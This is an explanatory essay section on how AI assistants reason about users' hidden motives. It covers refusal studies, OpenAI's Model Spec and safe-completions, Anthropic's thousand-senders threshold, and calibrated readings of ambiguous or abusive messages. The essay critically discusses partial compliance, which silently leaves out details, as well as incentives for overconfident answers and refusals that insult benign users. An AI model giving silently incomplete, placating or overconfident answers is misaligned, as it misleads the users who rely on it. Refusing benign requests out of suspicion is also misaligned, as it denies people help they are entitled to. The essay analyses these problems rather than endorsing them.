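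*Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in which experts were more likely to accept a wrongly harsh decision if they believed it came from an AI. This result makes human review look less reliable as a safeguard, although a bad grade is different from an accusation of lying. In an experiment described in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), low-confidence advice led people to reject even accurate suggestions. People found an AI more useful when its confidence was high, but they also found well-calibrated systems more useful, so developers who want satisfied users have a reason to make their models sound surer than they should and a reason to calibrate them.

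### Judging the user

When an assistant suspects its own user, a refusal can come across as an accusation. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how users react to refusals. They wrote neutral-sounding questions and paired each with a benign and a malicious motive. For example, a user asks for classic jokes, either to put in a light-hearted coffee-table book or to rework into something offensive to certain groups.

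In total, 480 participants took on these roles and rated 3,840 answers. Each answer was full help, a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a refusal that offered something related, or what the researchers call partial compliance. A partially compliant answer gives general information but leaves out the details someone would need to act on it, with no mention that anything is missing.

The user's motive made almost no difference to the ratings. Ratings depended most on whether the answer matched the participant's expectations, then on how much help it gave. Participants liked full help best even when they were playing someone malicious. Partial compliance came second, lowering positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The nine models the researchers tested rarely answered this way, and most of the reward models used to train assistants gave such answers low scores.

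Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should concentrate on writing better refusals instead of detecting intent. The study supports writing better refusals, at least for people playing a role in a single exchange. It can't show that this should replace detecting intent, because users' reactions don't measure harm, and a person who wants to hurt someone will be pleased to get help.

Partial compliance also has a problem with honesty. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's guidance for its models, describes deliberately vague answers meant to placate people as a violation of honesty. An assistant could keep most of the benefit by giving the general information and saying that it has left out some details, but that would make the answer a partial refusal, and the study didn't test how people would react to it.

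### Charity, a thousand senders, or a safe answer

Developers have tried several ways of dealing with users whose motives they can't check, the simplest of which is to assume good intentions. The first version of OpenAI's public rules for its models, from 2024, included the default "Assume best intentions from the user or developer" (*On OpenAI's Model Spec*). OpenAI published the current version on October 29, 2026. Faithfulness to human intent is one of its five core values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. A new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what people intend, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar in philosophy and practice to the version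 before it.

OpenAI can give users the benefit of the doubt without believing that they all mean well. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, include the sentence "We assume the very best of our users" but also provide for monitoring users and cutting off those who break the rules. Monitoring makes charity safer because OpenAI can still stop someone after a generous answer.

In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to think about everyone who might plausibly send the same message. Its example is 1,000 users asking which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most are probably curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find and gives the few with bad intentions little help. Claude can therefore tell all of them what not to mix, and why. A request for detailed instructions for making such gases at home should make Claude more hesitant.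 The constitution is dated January 2026 and was still on Anthropic's website in late November.

This exercise applies the threshold rule to a whole group of users. Let B be the cost of refusing a legitimate user and H the harm from helping a malicious one. Refusing is better when the share of malicious senders is greater than

B / (B + H)

If helping one malicious user does 999,999 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one, the assistant should refuse when more than one sender in a million is malicious. Anthropic mentions this extreme and the opposite one, where a task is so harmless or useful that Claude should do it even if most people asking have bad intentions. Claude doesn't have to decide what this particular user wants in either case. It can decline and still truthfully tell the user that they are probably not malicious.

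One weakness of the exercise is that nobody can easily count the senders. An assistant that imagines 200 bad actors among the 1,000 will refuse far more often than one that imagines two. Users can also try to change the estimate by giving a reason for their request. Claude can't verify the reason, but Anthropic argues that it still affects how likely each interpretation is. It also argues that someone who lies to get help takes on part of the responsibility for what follows.

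OpenAI's other approach avoids much of this guesswork by judging whether the answer is safe. *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, published with GPT-5 in August 2025, gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework. The user could be preparing a July 4th display, doing a school project or building explosives. OpenAI trains the model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits. It might explain how to set up a display safely and leave out the figures that would mostly help someone build a bomb. OpenAI reports that models trained this way were safer and more helpful than models trained to refuse, especially on questions with both harmless and harmful uses.

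Judging the answer works well when the assistant can leave out the dangerous part and still be useful. It works less well when a professional, such as a licensed fireworks technician, needs the same details as a criminal. The assistant also still needs to pay attention to what users reveal about themselves. In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude should help someone who asks how to whittle a knife, but not someone who adds that they want to kill their sister with it. The instructions would be identical and nearly always harmless, so only the stated motive justifies the refusal. Claude may also stay wary for the rest of that conversation, even if the user claims it was a joke.

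An assistant can choose an answer that would be acceptable whoever is asking, and change it when the user provides real evidence of a motive. The question "how do I whittle a knife?" contains no such evidence, and guessing at a motive would only insult people.

### An answer that keeps doubt usable

The thousand-senders exercise also works for the message that a user wants help with. If 1,000 users paste in "Fine. Do what you want." and 17% of the senders meant to hurt, a chatbot that suspects the sender will wrong 830 people. One that assures every user that nothing is the matter will mislead 170. A better answer would be useful to all 1,000 users:

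> She may be giving you the go-ahead, or she may have been busy and wanted to end the conversation. Most people who send this mean something like that. There's maybe a one in six chance that she meant it to sting. I'd take that more seriously if you argued today, or if she normally writes much more warmly. You could reply, "Great, but I'd love it if you came too. Are you sure you don't mind?"

A rough weight such as "maybe one in six" is more informative than a bare list of possibilities, and less misleading than "17.4%", which implies more precision than a reading of five words can support. If the model has no basis for estimating how common a motive is, its answer should make that clear instead of giving an invented fraction.

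Naming the clues behind a suspected motive lets users correct the model with facts they already have. The useful clues are those with large likelihood ratios, such as a curt message from a friend who nearly always writes warmly. The full stop after "Fine" would be a poor clue, because kind people type full stops too.

The suggested reply is sensible under every interpretation. If the sender was happy with the plan, she gets an invitation, and if she was hurt, she can easily say so without having been accused of anything. An AI agent that handles someone's mail can treat an urgent request for bank details the same way, by holding the payment and calling the colleague on a number it already has. The call protects the company if the request came from a thief, and takes two minutes of the colleague's time if it was honest.

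An AI can keep several interpretations open while giving more weight to the likelier ones. If the message is "Nobody wanted you there anyway", an answer that gives kind and unkind readings equal weight is miscalibrated. It may also be the kind of evasion that Anthropic's honesty rules prohibit.

### When the danger is real

An even-handed answer can fail someone whose partner is abusive. They may already doubt their own judgement, and a chatbot that offers an innocent explanation for every message could keep them in the relationship longer. An abuser's messages can also look harmless individually, so a model that assesses each one separately may never detect the abuse.

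A pattern of messages can be far stronger evidence of a motive than any one message in it, so a calibrated AI can judge the messages together. Suppose someone who wants to control the reader is twice as likely as anyone else to send each message. One such message raises the probability of that motive from 5% to about 10%. Eight of them, if independent, would have a combined likelihood ratio of 256 and raise it from 5% to about 93%.

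Several messages from one person are rarely independent evidence of a motive. Someone who is curt with everybody will send eight curt messages without wanting to control anyone. A pattern is most informative when an innocent habit can't explain it. For example, haste and a blunt style are poor explanations if a partner's messages turn cold only when the user plans to see friends, and turn warm again when the user cancels. An AI that has all those messages should tell the user plainly that they look controlling.

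A pattern can also mislead if the user selected the messages. A harmless friend who sends one curt message in a hundred will send ten in a thousand, and those ten look damning on their own. The AI can ask the user for the messages before and after them, including the user's own.

An AI shouldn't wait until it is sure of a partner's motive before offering help with safety. If failing to mention a helpline to an abused user is 99 times as bad as mentioning it to someone who doesn't need it, the AI should mention it whenever the chance of abuse is above 1%, which is far below the threshold for calling the partner an abuser. The user also doesn't need to know the partner's motive to act on what the partner does. Threats, control of someone's money and demands to see their phone are dangerous whether they come from cruelty, jealousy or fear of being left.
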